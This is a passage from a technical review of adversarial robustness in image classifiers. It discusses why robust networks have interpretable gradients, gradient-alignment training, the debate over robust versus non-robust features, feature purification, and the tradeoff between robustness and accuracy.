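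We can split the gradient at x into a part parallel to x and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to the score at x, so it is wasted if the gradient's norm is capped. Ordinary training on x alone does not remove it, because it has no effect on the output there. If we add a little noise to x, the perpendicular part starts to affect the output, and a penalty on the resulting change will shrink it. An adversarial perturbation exposes it more efficiently than random noise does.

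This account could explain where the static in a standard network's gradient comes from and why robust training removes it, but it is incomplete. Under it, the ideal gradients for "panda", "gibbon" and "truck" at a photograph of a panda would all be pictures of that same panda, some of them in negative. Following any of them would at first only strengthen or weaken the picture's contrast. The gradients of real robust networks can turn one animal into another, so they must contain something that a copy of the input does not.

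The theorem may also apply poorly to large image collections. It concerns "sparse" data, where examples are too few or too unrelated for any structure to connect them. When the team trained networks on part of MNIST, the gradients resembled the images less as data augmentation (extra training images made by altering the originals) increased.

### The direction of the decision boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) argues that a gradient should show the normal vector of the nearest decision boundary, the direction that crosses the boundary at a right angle. Near that boundary, this vector gives the combination of pixel changes that most affects the choice between the two classes.

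For a linear classifier, the gradient is normal to the decision boundary. A ReLU network divides the space of images into a huge number of regions and computes a different linear function in each. The gradient at x depends only on the region that contains x. If the real boundary lies in another region, the gradient may be normal to the boundary that the network would have if the linear function at x applied everywhere.

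The gradient is a better guide when it changes slowly. Let x′ be the nearest boundary point and n the gradient there, which is normal to the boundary. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, then

$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

Robustness lowers one factor on the right, λ, by smoothing the network, but raises the other, the distance to the boundary. In the ImageNet ResNet-50s that Wang and colleagues tested, the average distance to the nearest boundary point they could find was 0.55 for the standard network and 2.6 for one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The smoothing outweighed the greater distance, and the average difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the boundary was 8.48 for the standard network and only 0.41 for the robust one.

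These differences are hard to interpret because the team did not adjust for the size of the gradients. If both gradients shrink by a factor of 20, so does the difference between them, even if their directions agree no better than before. Shrinkage on that scale is plausible, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that in a different pair of ResNet-50s, the robust network's loss gradients were about 53 times smaller on average.

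A second difficulty is that a boundary's normal vector need not look meaningful. An adversarial example crosses a standard network's nearest boundary, and the perturbation that takes it there looks like noise. Wang and colleagues' own measurements support this. They calculated how much of the positive part of each gradient fell inside a human-drawn box around the object. The share was 47% for the standard network and 60% for the robust one, whether they took the gradient at the image or at the boundary. Getting closer to the boundary's normal therefore made no difference in either network, whereas robust training improved both gradients equally, so it must have changed the boundary itself.

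Some evidence does support the explanation. Within the standard network, images whose gradients agreed better with the boundary tended to have more of the gradient inside the box, with a correlation of 0.46. Averaging gradients along the path from the boundary to the image, which takes in several nearby boundaries, raised the standard network's share of gradient inside the box to 54%. Still, the explanation leaves open why a robust network's boundaries face in meaningful directions.

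### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation based on the data manifold. Almost all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like realistic images. The manifold is an idealised curved surface that contains the realistic images and has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. To approximate it for CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 pixel values, the team trained a network to compress each image into 128 numbers and reconstruct it. This gave 128 directions in which a given image could change while staying realistic. These directions make up the tangent space at that image. Changes within this space are called on-manifold, and changes at right angles to it are called off-manifold.

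One can split a gradient in the same way. If it pointed in a random direction, only about 4% of its squared length (128 out of 3,072) would be on-manifold, and the rest would look like noise. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the off-manifold share of the gradient equals a ratio of responses to very small random noise:

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} = \lim_{\sigma\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}$$

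Here u is normally distributed noise of strength σ, and u_off is its off-manifold part. The proof uses the same linear approximation as before, in which a small u changes the output by about ∇f(x)·u. A model's gradients therefore lie close to the manifold exactly when the model responds much less to off-manifold noise than to noise in general. The team calls this property relative off-manifold robustness.

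**The ideal classifier.** The equivalence doesn't show that on-manifold gradients are what a good classifier should have. For that, Srinivas and colleagues turned to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of every image under every class and computes the probability of each class from these. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid y) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$$

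The first term on the right is the direction in which x becomes more probable as an image of class y. The sum averages these directions over all the classes, weighted by each class's probability. All these directions lie in the tangent space, so the gradient does too.

The subtraction also removes whatever the classes have in common. Suppose cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds. Making the background more typical then raises the probability of the image equally under both classes, so the background terms cancel. The team divides an image into the signal, which is related to the label, and the distractor, which is not. They conjecture that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when the gradients follow the signal.

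"Signal" here means anything in the image that is statistically informative about the label. If horses in the training data usually stand under a blue sky, the sky is part of the signal, and the ideal classifier's gradient will include it. In a dataset with many varied classes, nearly everything in the picture may carry some information about the label, leaving no distractor to remove.

**Why robust training would approach it.** Neither adversarial training nor a gradient penalty refers to the manifold, so it isn't obvious why either would favour on-manifold gradients. Srinivas and colleagues answer by splitting the penalised loss:

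$$L(x) + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$$

To tell realistic images apart, the network must change its output along the manifold from a cat to a dog. Shrinking the on-manifold part of the gradient therefore makes the training images harder to classify, while shrinking the off-manifold part does not, since no training image lies in that direction. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part of the gradient first.

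This argument is exact for a linear model. With a penalty on squared weights, the best weights are always a combination of the training images. If those images lie on a flat surface, the weights do too, and perturbations at right angles to that surface don't change the model's output. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous proof. A deep network may not be able to adjust the two parts of its gradient independently, which complicates the argument.

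To test the argument, they took the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier and measured how much the output changed under on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same size. Three regimes appeared with all three training methods.

| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Larger than the on-manifold response, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Not aligned |
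| Bayes-aligned robustness | Smaller than the on-manifold response | Roughly constant | High | Aligned |
| Excessive robustness | Small | Falling | Falls steeply | Less aligned |

As the argument predicts, the penalty first removes the part of the gradient that contributes little to accuracy. Accuracy falls once the penalty starts to remove the part that the network uses to classify correctly.

The alignment scores come from the comparison with a diffusion model described earlier. The team computed the direction in which an image becomes more probable by subtracting a noisy image from the diffusion model's estimate of its clean version and dividing by the noise variance. On CIFAR-10, similarity peaked in the middle regime. On small ImageNet images, similarity also declined in excessively robust networks. For full-size ImageNet, the team used existing robust networks, none of which was robust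 enough to show a decline.

The diffusion model's direction is not quite the right standard because it includes changes to the background, which the ideal classifier's gradient leaves out if the background is a distractor. To address this, the team ran a separate experiment in which they placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor, then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network responded less to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

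*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of all inputs in which a network recognizes a given concept. Samples from the set that CLIP matches with "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise to people, so the set must extend far beyond images of actual bedrooms. Among the networks studied, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets. This fits the idea that robust training removes responses to directions in which realistic images never vary, though the finding doesn't involve gradients.

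*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* cites the off-manifold explanation as a reason for relying on adversarially trained networks.

### Where the explanations conflict

The boundary explanation and the off-manifold explanation fit together. If a standard network responds strongly to off-manifold changes, a short off-manifold step is enough to cross its nearest boundary, and the normal vector at that point looks like noise. Robust training pushes the boundary farther away in those directions. The nearest boundary is then one that a realistic change would cross, so its normal vector looks like a realistic change.

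The resemblance explanation is harder to reconcile with the other two because it describes a different ideal gradient. For a picture of a dog, the gradient for "cat" should look like the dog if gradients copy the image, but like a change from dog to cat if they follow the manifold. The generated images described earlier support the manifold explanation. A picture of a single gradient is often not enough to tell which explanation is right, since either kind of gradient may trace the dog's outline. Both explanations may be right for different data, with copying more common when training examples are few or unrelated. Walker and colleagues leave the transition between the two cases to future work.

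Only the off-manifold explanation predicts that alignment should fall again when the budget is too large. In the linear case alignment equals robustness, so the two always rise together. The boundary explanation predicts that larger budgets bring the gradient ever closer to the boundary's normal vector. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues tested two ℓ∞-robust ImageNet networks and found a smaller difference in the one trained with the larger budget (1.61 against 2.25).

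The fall in alignment that Srinivas and colleagues observed therefore supports their account, but not decisively. Accuracy fell too, and a network that can no longer recognise dogs would probably have poor dog gradients almost regardless of the cause. It would be more convincing to compare networks that are equally accurate but differ in how strongly they respond to on-manifold changes.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

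If meaningful gradients and robustness are aspects of the same property, then giving a model meaningful gradients should also make it robust. The equivalence that Srinivas and colleagues proved holds in both directions, but it shows only that a model is more robust to off-manifold changes than to others under very small random noise, which is a much easier test than a real attack.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, carried it out. They trained networks on unperturbed images with the loss

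$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\; g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

where f_c is the score for class c and g(x, c) is a reference gradient, a direction that should make image x look more like class c. The cosine depends only on the angle between the two, so the added term does not directly reward small gradients. This matters because a penalty on size is already known to produce robustness.

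The difficulty is finding reference gradients without borrowing them from a robust network, which would make the experiment circular. Ganz and colleagues tried four sources. Three of them simply point from x towards an example of the target class:

- one arbitrary training image of that class;
- the average of all its training images;
- the training image of that class closest to x, out of a limited sample.

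The fourth uses a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid c) - \nabla\log p(x)$$

so one can subtract the model's output without a class label from its output with the label c. The team did this at a moderate noise level, because the two outputs are nearly identical when there is little noise and have little to do with the image when there is a lot.

They began with a toy problem that illustrates the off-manifold explanation. The manifold was a known straight line in a plane, and the data points lay along it in clusters that alternated between two classes. A standard network classified them perfectly, but its boundaries ran close alongside the line. A PGD attack reduced its accuracy to zero, even though the perturbations were too small to move a point into the other class's region. The closest-example method gives reference gradients that point along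 the line. A network trained with these gradients was also perfectly accurate on unperturbed points, and it kept 75.5% accuracy under the same attack.

On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18s and attacked them with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
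| Aligned to the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to the closest example | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to the diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four sources gave substantial robustness, and the diffusion model gave the most. It came within about five points of ℓ2 adversarial training under ℓ2 attacks, but fell well short of ℓ∞ adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks. It also lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, more than adversarial training did.

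These networks are unlikely to have merely learned to mislead attackers. Their training shapes the gradients that many attacks follow, but AutoAttack also includes attacks that don't use gradients. No set of attacks can rule the possibility out, though. The robustness also extended to some settings beyond those in the table. When the ℓ2 budget was doubled to 1, the network aligned to the diffusion model kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for a network adversarially trained at the original ℓ2 budget. It also did better than that network on five of seven other kinds of attack. But when the ℓ∞ budget was doubled to 16/255, its accuracy fell to 1.9%.

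Results on other datasets were mixed. On STL, with only 5,000 training images, aligning to the diffusion model gave much higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training, which is known to need a lot of data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two methods were about equal against ℓ2 attacks, at 29.3% and 30.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, the aligned network reached 25.2% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks but only 5.5% against ℓ∞ attacks.

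Ganz and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients imply robustness. In their method, increasing the weight λ on the alignment term made changes to images more meaningful and models more robust. Adding the term to existing forms of adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 5.3 points.

It is less clear that alignment with human perception caused the robustness. In the class-average method, the reference gradient is the class average minus the image, which is the gradient of a simple classifier that picks the class whose average image is closest. The method therefore pushes a deep network towards a simple, smooth function, and the smoothness could account for the robustness. The loss also leaves out gradient size, but that does not guarantee that the gradients stayed the same size.

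Bansal and Kancharla, in *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a computational model of an early stage of human vision as their reference. They report AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 57% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 23% for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, very close to those of the diffusion method. But their loss also rewards stability under noise, which is itself a form of robust training, so the result gives little evidence about the effect of alignment alone.

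Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much cruder reference, a map of the edges in the image. They trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet so that its class gradients matched this map. The model reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved. The researchers take this as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness.

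However, an edge map is the same whichever class the gradient is for, so it contains no information about how to make a dog look more like a cat. It may improve robustness because, if the gradients of all the likely classes point in the same direction, a small perturbation can change the differences between their scores only by moving along that direction, which limits an attacker's options. Gradients can evidently look orderly, and the network can gain real robustness, without the gradients showing what distinguishes one class from another.

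## Which features does adversarial training make a model drop?

Adversarial training makes an image classifier rely less on faint patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Experiments from 2019 showed that ordinary photographs contain such patterns and that standard networks use them. It is less settled how adversarial training changes the features inside the network. One account is that a robust model drops whole features, while a rival account is that it keeps nearly the same features as a standard model and training removes a small contaminating part from each.

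The 2019 experiments also showed that some of the static in a standard network's gradient is useful for classifying realistic images. This complicates the off-manifold explanation of readable gradients. Under that explanation, the static is a response to changes that never occur in realistic images, so it would be useless for classifying them.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the terms exact definitions for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful if its correlation with y over the data is at least ρ, a number above zero:

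$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when γ is zero, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

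Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that for a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, the left side of the second condition equals the feature's usefulness minus ε times its sensitivity, which is the most the feature can change per unit of perturbation. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and the perturbation budget ε is 0.25. The attack lowers the correlation to 0.05 for a feature with a sensitivity of 1, and to −0.7 for a feature with a sensitivity of 4.

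Ordinary training rewards features only for predicting the label, so it favors a cat's ears no more than an equally predictive speckle. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, when the non-robust features indicate the wrong class, and so discourages the model from using them.

How strongly it discourages them depends on the budget. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two classes that form bell-shaped clouds with opposite means and the same spread. The standard classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance s. Robust training keeps the mean but replaces s with

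$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where 1/λ grows with the budget. Suppose one coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, but a much smaller perturbation reverses the second. The standard classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. With 1/λ at 0.1, the robust weights are about 0.84 and 0.73. The fragile coordinate loses most of its influence, but the classifier still uses it.

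### Training on a robust model's features

To find out whether real photographs contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to build a training set with only the robust kind.

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random.
3. Adjust the random image until the robust network's representation of it nearly matches that of x, as in the inversion experiment described earlier.
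4. Give the adjusted image the label of x.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. Whatever remains of the randomly chosen image is unrelated to the label, so only the features that the robust network uses should still predict the label. This assumes that the adjustment doesn't change any other features, which nobody can check directly. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1.

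| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on images made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on images made with the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A new network trained in the ordinary way on the robust network's images became partly robust, although it never saw an adversarial example. The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture, so the images weren't simply encoding the robust network's weights.

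However, much of the robustness did not carry over to the new network. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77% on the images it was trained on, 62% on unseen images made by the same procedure, and 48% on ordinary test images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of about 19% at a budget of 0.5. The figure ranged from 8% without data augmentation to 21% with flips, crops and colour changes. They concluded that removing non-robust features from the data is not enough to make a model reliably robust, because some of the vulnerability comes from the model and its training.

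### Training on wrongly labelled adversarial images

In their other, stranger experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard network and chose a target class for each training image. They perturbed the image, using 100 steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigned it to the target class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. A new network trained on it should have learned nothing true about cats or trucks.

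When the team chose the target classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet was 87.9%.

In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat had the label "deer". A network that relied on the visible features of cats would therefore call every cat in the test set a deer. The new network still gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the next class for only 16.2%. When the team made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network gave the true label for 5.8% and the next class for 65.5%, so it had mostly learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels.

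The perturbations that fool a standard network therefore contain information that also helps classify unperturbed photographs, even though people see nothing in them. This could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since the two networks would both have learned the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, and the architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

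### Objections to the wrong-label experiment

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies from its authors. Three of the comments offered other explanations of the wrong-label result.

PGD might have put faint traces of ordinary visible features into the images. With random targets, the visible features start out unrelated to the labels, so making each image labelled "dog" slightly more doglike creates a correlation that a network could learn. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with ten provably robust linear features. A linear classifier trained on only these features of the random-target images got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set right. This is a lower bound on the leakage, since a more flexible classifier might have found more. Goh compared it with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so leakage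 could account for a larger share of the accuracy than that comparison suggests. On the fixed-target images, the same method gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the fixed-target result. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out such leakage.

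*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% on the test set. In Wallace's view, the labels pass on what the first network had learned, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often have green backgrounds, the second can learn from that label that green suggests "frog", which is often true. Distillation works only if the first network's mistakes come from features that are useful on other images.

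The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran suggested that PGD moves an image partly along the manifold, which adds real features of the target class, and partly off it, which adds none. To keep only the off-manifold part, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and changed the attack to minimise

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,L(f_i, x, y)\,]$$

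The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target class, and the second keeps the other networks fᵢ on the true class y. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these examples fooled f 98.6% of the time, but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. The new network gave the true label for 2.5% of test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned nothing useful from these perturbations.

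Adversarial examples of this kind exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran also showed that such quirks can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

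Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, which means that fixing a model's quirks would not make it robust. They also pointed out that the featureless examples failed to transfer between networks, as their explanation of transfer predicts. The featureless examples are also evidence against Wallace's reading, because their labels match the first network's answers just as closely, yet a second network trained on them learns nothing useful.

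Nakkiran's results raise doubt about how strongly networks prefer non-robust features. With ordinary ℓ∞ PGD, Nakkiran's new network gave the true label for 23.7% of test images and the shifted label for 40.4%. It gave the true label more often than chance but relied more on the visible features, so the preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found depends on the details of the attack.

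### Are non-robust features useful outside classification?

A pattern can help predict labels without being useful for much else. Following Ilyas and colleagues, Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on them with ordinary classification and three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes noise. The team then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation and divided its accuracy by what the same training method achieved with natural images.

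The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust images. On Tiny ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, respectively. Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods. A perturbation designed to raise the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while one aimed at the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not "real" features.

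This doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition requires only a correlation with the label. We should also expect part of the result, given how the non-robust images are made. Each looks like a randomly chosen photograph, and only a faint perturbation connects it to its label. A method that never sees labels will mostly learn to represent the visible photograph, which in this dataset is unrelated to the label. The finding still suggests that a model's training task affects which non-robust features it learns, so conclusions from classifiers may not apply to models trained in other ways.

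### Feature purification

The discussion so far treats features as separate items that a model either uses or does not, but the formal definition also allows mixtures of them. Goh pointed out that a robust, useful feature mixed with a little of a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, although its usefulness and fragility come from different parts. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their fixed-target experiment excludes this case. An attack would change only the useless part, so the new network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

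Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that the features of standard networks are in fact contaminated, but with something that is weakly related to the label. They proved this for a network with one hidden layer and data of a particular form. Each input is x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are d basic patterns at right angles to one another, z says how much of each pattern is present, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d patterns appear in any one input. The label is the sign of a weighted vote, ⟨w\*, z⟩, over the patterns present. After ordinary training, many neurons have weights of roughly the form

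$$w_i \approx \underbrace{\Theta(1)\,\mathbf{M}_j}_{\text{pure feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j'\ne j}\Theta\!\Big(\frac{k}{d}\Big)\,w^{\star}_{j'}\,\mathbf{M}_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}}$$

where Θ hides constant factors. The neuron mostly detects one pattern, but it also responds very slightly to all the others.

The dense mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs. If d is 10,000 and k is 27, each coefficient in the mixture is about 0.003, ignoring constants. An input of length 1 contains only 27 patterns, whose contributions partly cancel, so it changes the mixture's output by about 0.003. An attacker can instead use a perturbation of length 1 that contains a little of all 10,000 patterns, each with the sign that adds to the total. This changes the output by about 0.27, roughly a hundred times as much. The direction of attack is the same for every neuron and every network trained on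 the task, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The mixture arises because gradient descent changes each neuron in whatever direction correlates with the label on average. The vote over all patterns is one such direction, so each step adds a little of it. Ordinary training doesn't remove it, because natural inputs barely activate it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the network stays almost completely non-robust even with unlimited training examples. Subsequent adversarial training removes the mixture and makes the network robust to every perturbation within the budget, while changing the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their size.

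For evidence from real networks, they took a ResNet-34 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, kept its early layers fixed, and retrained the rest from random weights, first ordinarily and then adversarially. Ordinary training gave clean accuracy above 80% but zero robust accuracy, even though the early layers came from a robust network. Adversarial training then raised robust accuracy to over 42%, while most neurons in the layer under study kept weights similar to their earlier ones. Images that maximise a neuron's activation also became cleaner. In one example, a car mixed with clutter became just a car.

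Starting the adversarial stage from the ordinary weights makes the experiment more likely to find that features change little. The team also stopped this stage once accuracy had recovered, noting that individual neurons might otherwise drift or swap places. They defend the starting point by showing that adversarial training from random weights reaches almost the same robust accuracy (42.3%, against 42.2%). But models with the same accuracy can have different features, and most robust models are trained from random weights.

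The purification account may be compatible with the wrong-label experiment. The dense mixture points towards one class and away from the other, so a network trained on perturbations along it might learn something true about clean images. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that adding dense mixtures to training images would resemble what Ilyas and colleagues did, but they did not test whether this would reproduce the accuracies.

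### Strong, rare features and weak, common ones

Yuanzhi Li, a co-author of the purification paper, later helped develop a theory closer to that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) models an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear. Many others contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a faint texture. A network could classify clean images with low loss using either kind alone.

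Early in training, the growth rate of a neuron's weight on a feature depends on the sum, over all patches, of the feature's strength raised to a power. In Li and Li's simulation, the power is 3, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2, and fifteen patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust feature, so the weight on the non-robust feature grows faster. Once the network can use the non-robust feature to classify the training images well, the loss is almost zero, so the network learns little of the robust feature after that.

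Adversarial training begins the same way. But the attacker's budget in the simulation is 1.2, enough to cancel a feature of strength 1 completely. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attack erases it from the training images and its weight stops growing. The same attack leaves at least 0.8 of the robust feature's strength of 2, so that feature keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about the 150th pass through the data and then rose. Li and Li prove that both outcomes occur in general for data of this kind, with a two-layer network and a one-step attack.

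The proof assumes that images contain separate robust and non-robust features, so it can't show that photographs do. Li and Li also tracked networks during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Standard networks got better at classifying images that contained mainly non-robust features, while adversarially trained networks got better at classifying images that contained mainly robust ones. This fits the theory but is a weak test, because the non-robust images were made by matching a standard network's representation, and other standard networks probably represent them similarly.

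### What would a reader find inside a robust model?

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a standard network should have some features that a robust one lacks, and these should be the ones nobody can name. Dropping them may reduce accuracy, since they were predictive. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that no explanation of a standard model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, because a faithful explanation would have to include features people can't recognise. Techniques that produce tidier pictures from standard networks would then hide part of what those networks use.

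Li and Li's theory predicts that adversarial training replaces the model's main features with ones that the standard model had barely learned. A remnant of the non-robust features would be left, because adversarial training stops their growth without removing them.

If adversarial training purifies features, most neurons in a standard network would have a counterpart in the robust network trained from it that detects the same thing. The label "car" on a neuron in the standard network would correctly describe most of its weights and miss only the small part that an attacker exploits. Studying more photographs wouldn't reveal that part, because it has almost no effect on how the neuron responds to them.

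Part of the disagreement is about wording. The formal definition counts any function of the image as a feature, so cleaning a neuron can also be described as dropping one feature and learning a nearly identical one. The accounts do differ on how much the neurons change. The best evidence on this comes from networks that began adversarial training with a standard network's weights. For networks trained separately, one could compare how many features each represents, but not by counting neurons, because superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

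## Must a robust model be less accurate?

If adversarial training stops a model from using some features that predict the label, it should reduce clean accuracy, and so far it has. In at least one artificial task, this loss is mathematically unavoidable. Photographs probably lack the property that makes the loss unavoidable, and several results since 2020 suggest that a shortage of training data causes much of it. Even so, no robust model on the main public leaderboard matches the best standard classifiers. On ImageNet, robust models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than standard models of the same design.

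### A task where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose that p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

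An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 shifts each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class, a tiny change compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features now has a mean of −0.03y, and its accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature can move only from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, so it keeps its sign and its 95% accuracy.

A cleverer combination of the features doesn't help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

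$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To see why, call an input consistent if its strong feature matches its label, and conflicting if it doesn't. Let a and b be the classifier's error rates on consistent and conflicting inputs when there is no attack. Its clean error is then pa + (1−p)b.

The attack shifts the weak features by exactly the distance between the two class means. A consistent input from class +1 therefore turns into something statistically identical to an unattacked conflicting input from class −1, with a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. The classifier has to treat the two alike. Answering +1 is right for the attacked input and wrong for the unattacked one, so the classifier's accuracy on attacked consistent inputs is b. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked conflicting inputs is a. Since p is at least one half,

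$$\text{robust accuracy} \le pb + (1-p)a \le \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)b + pa\big] \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p at 0.95 the limit is 19δ, and the example obeys it.

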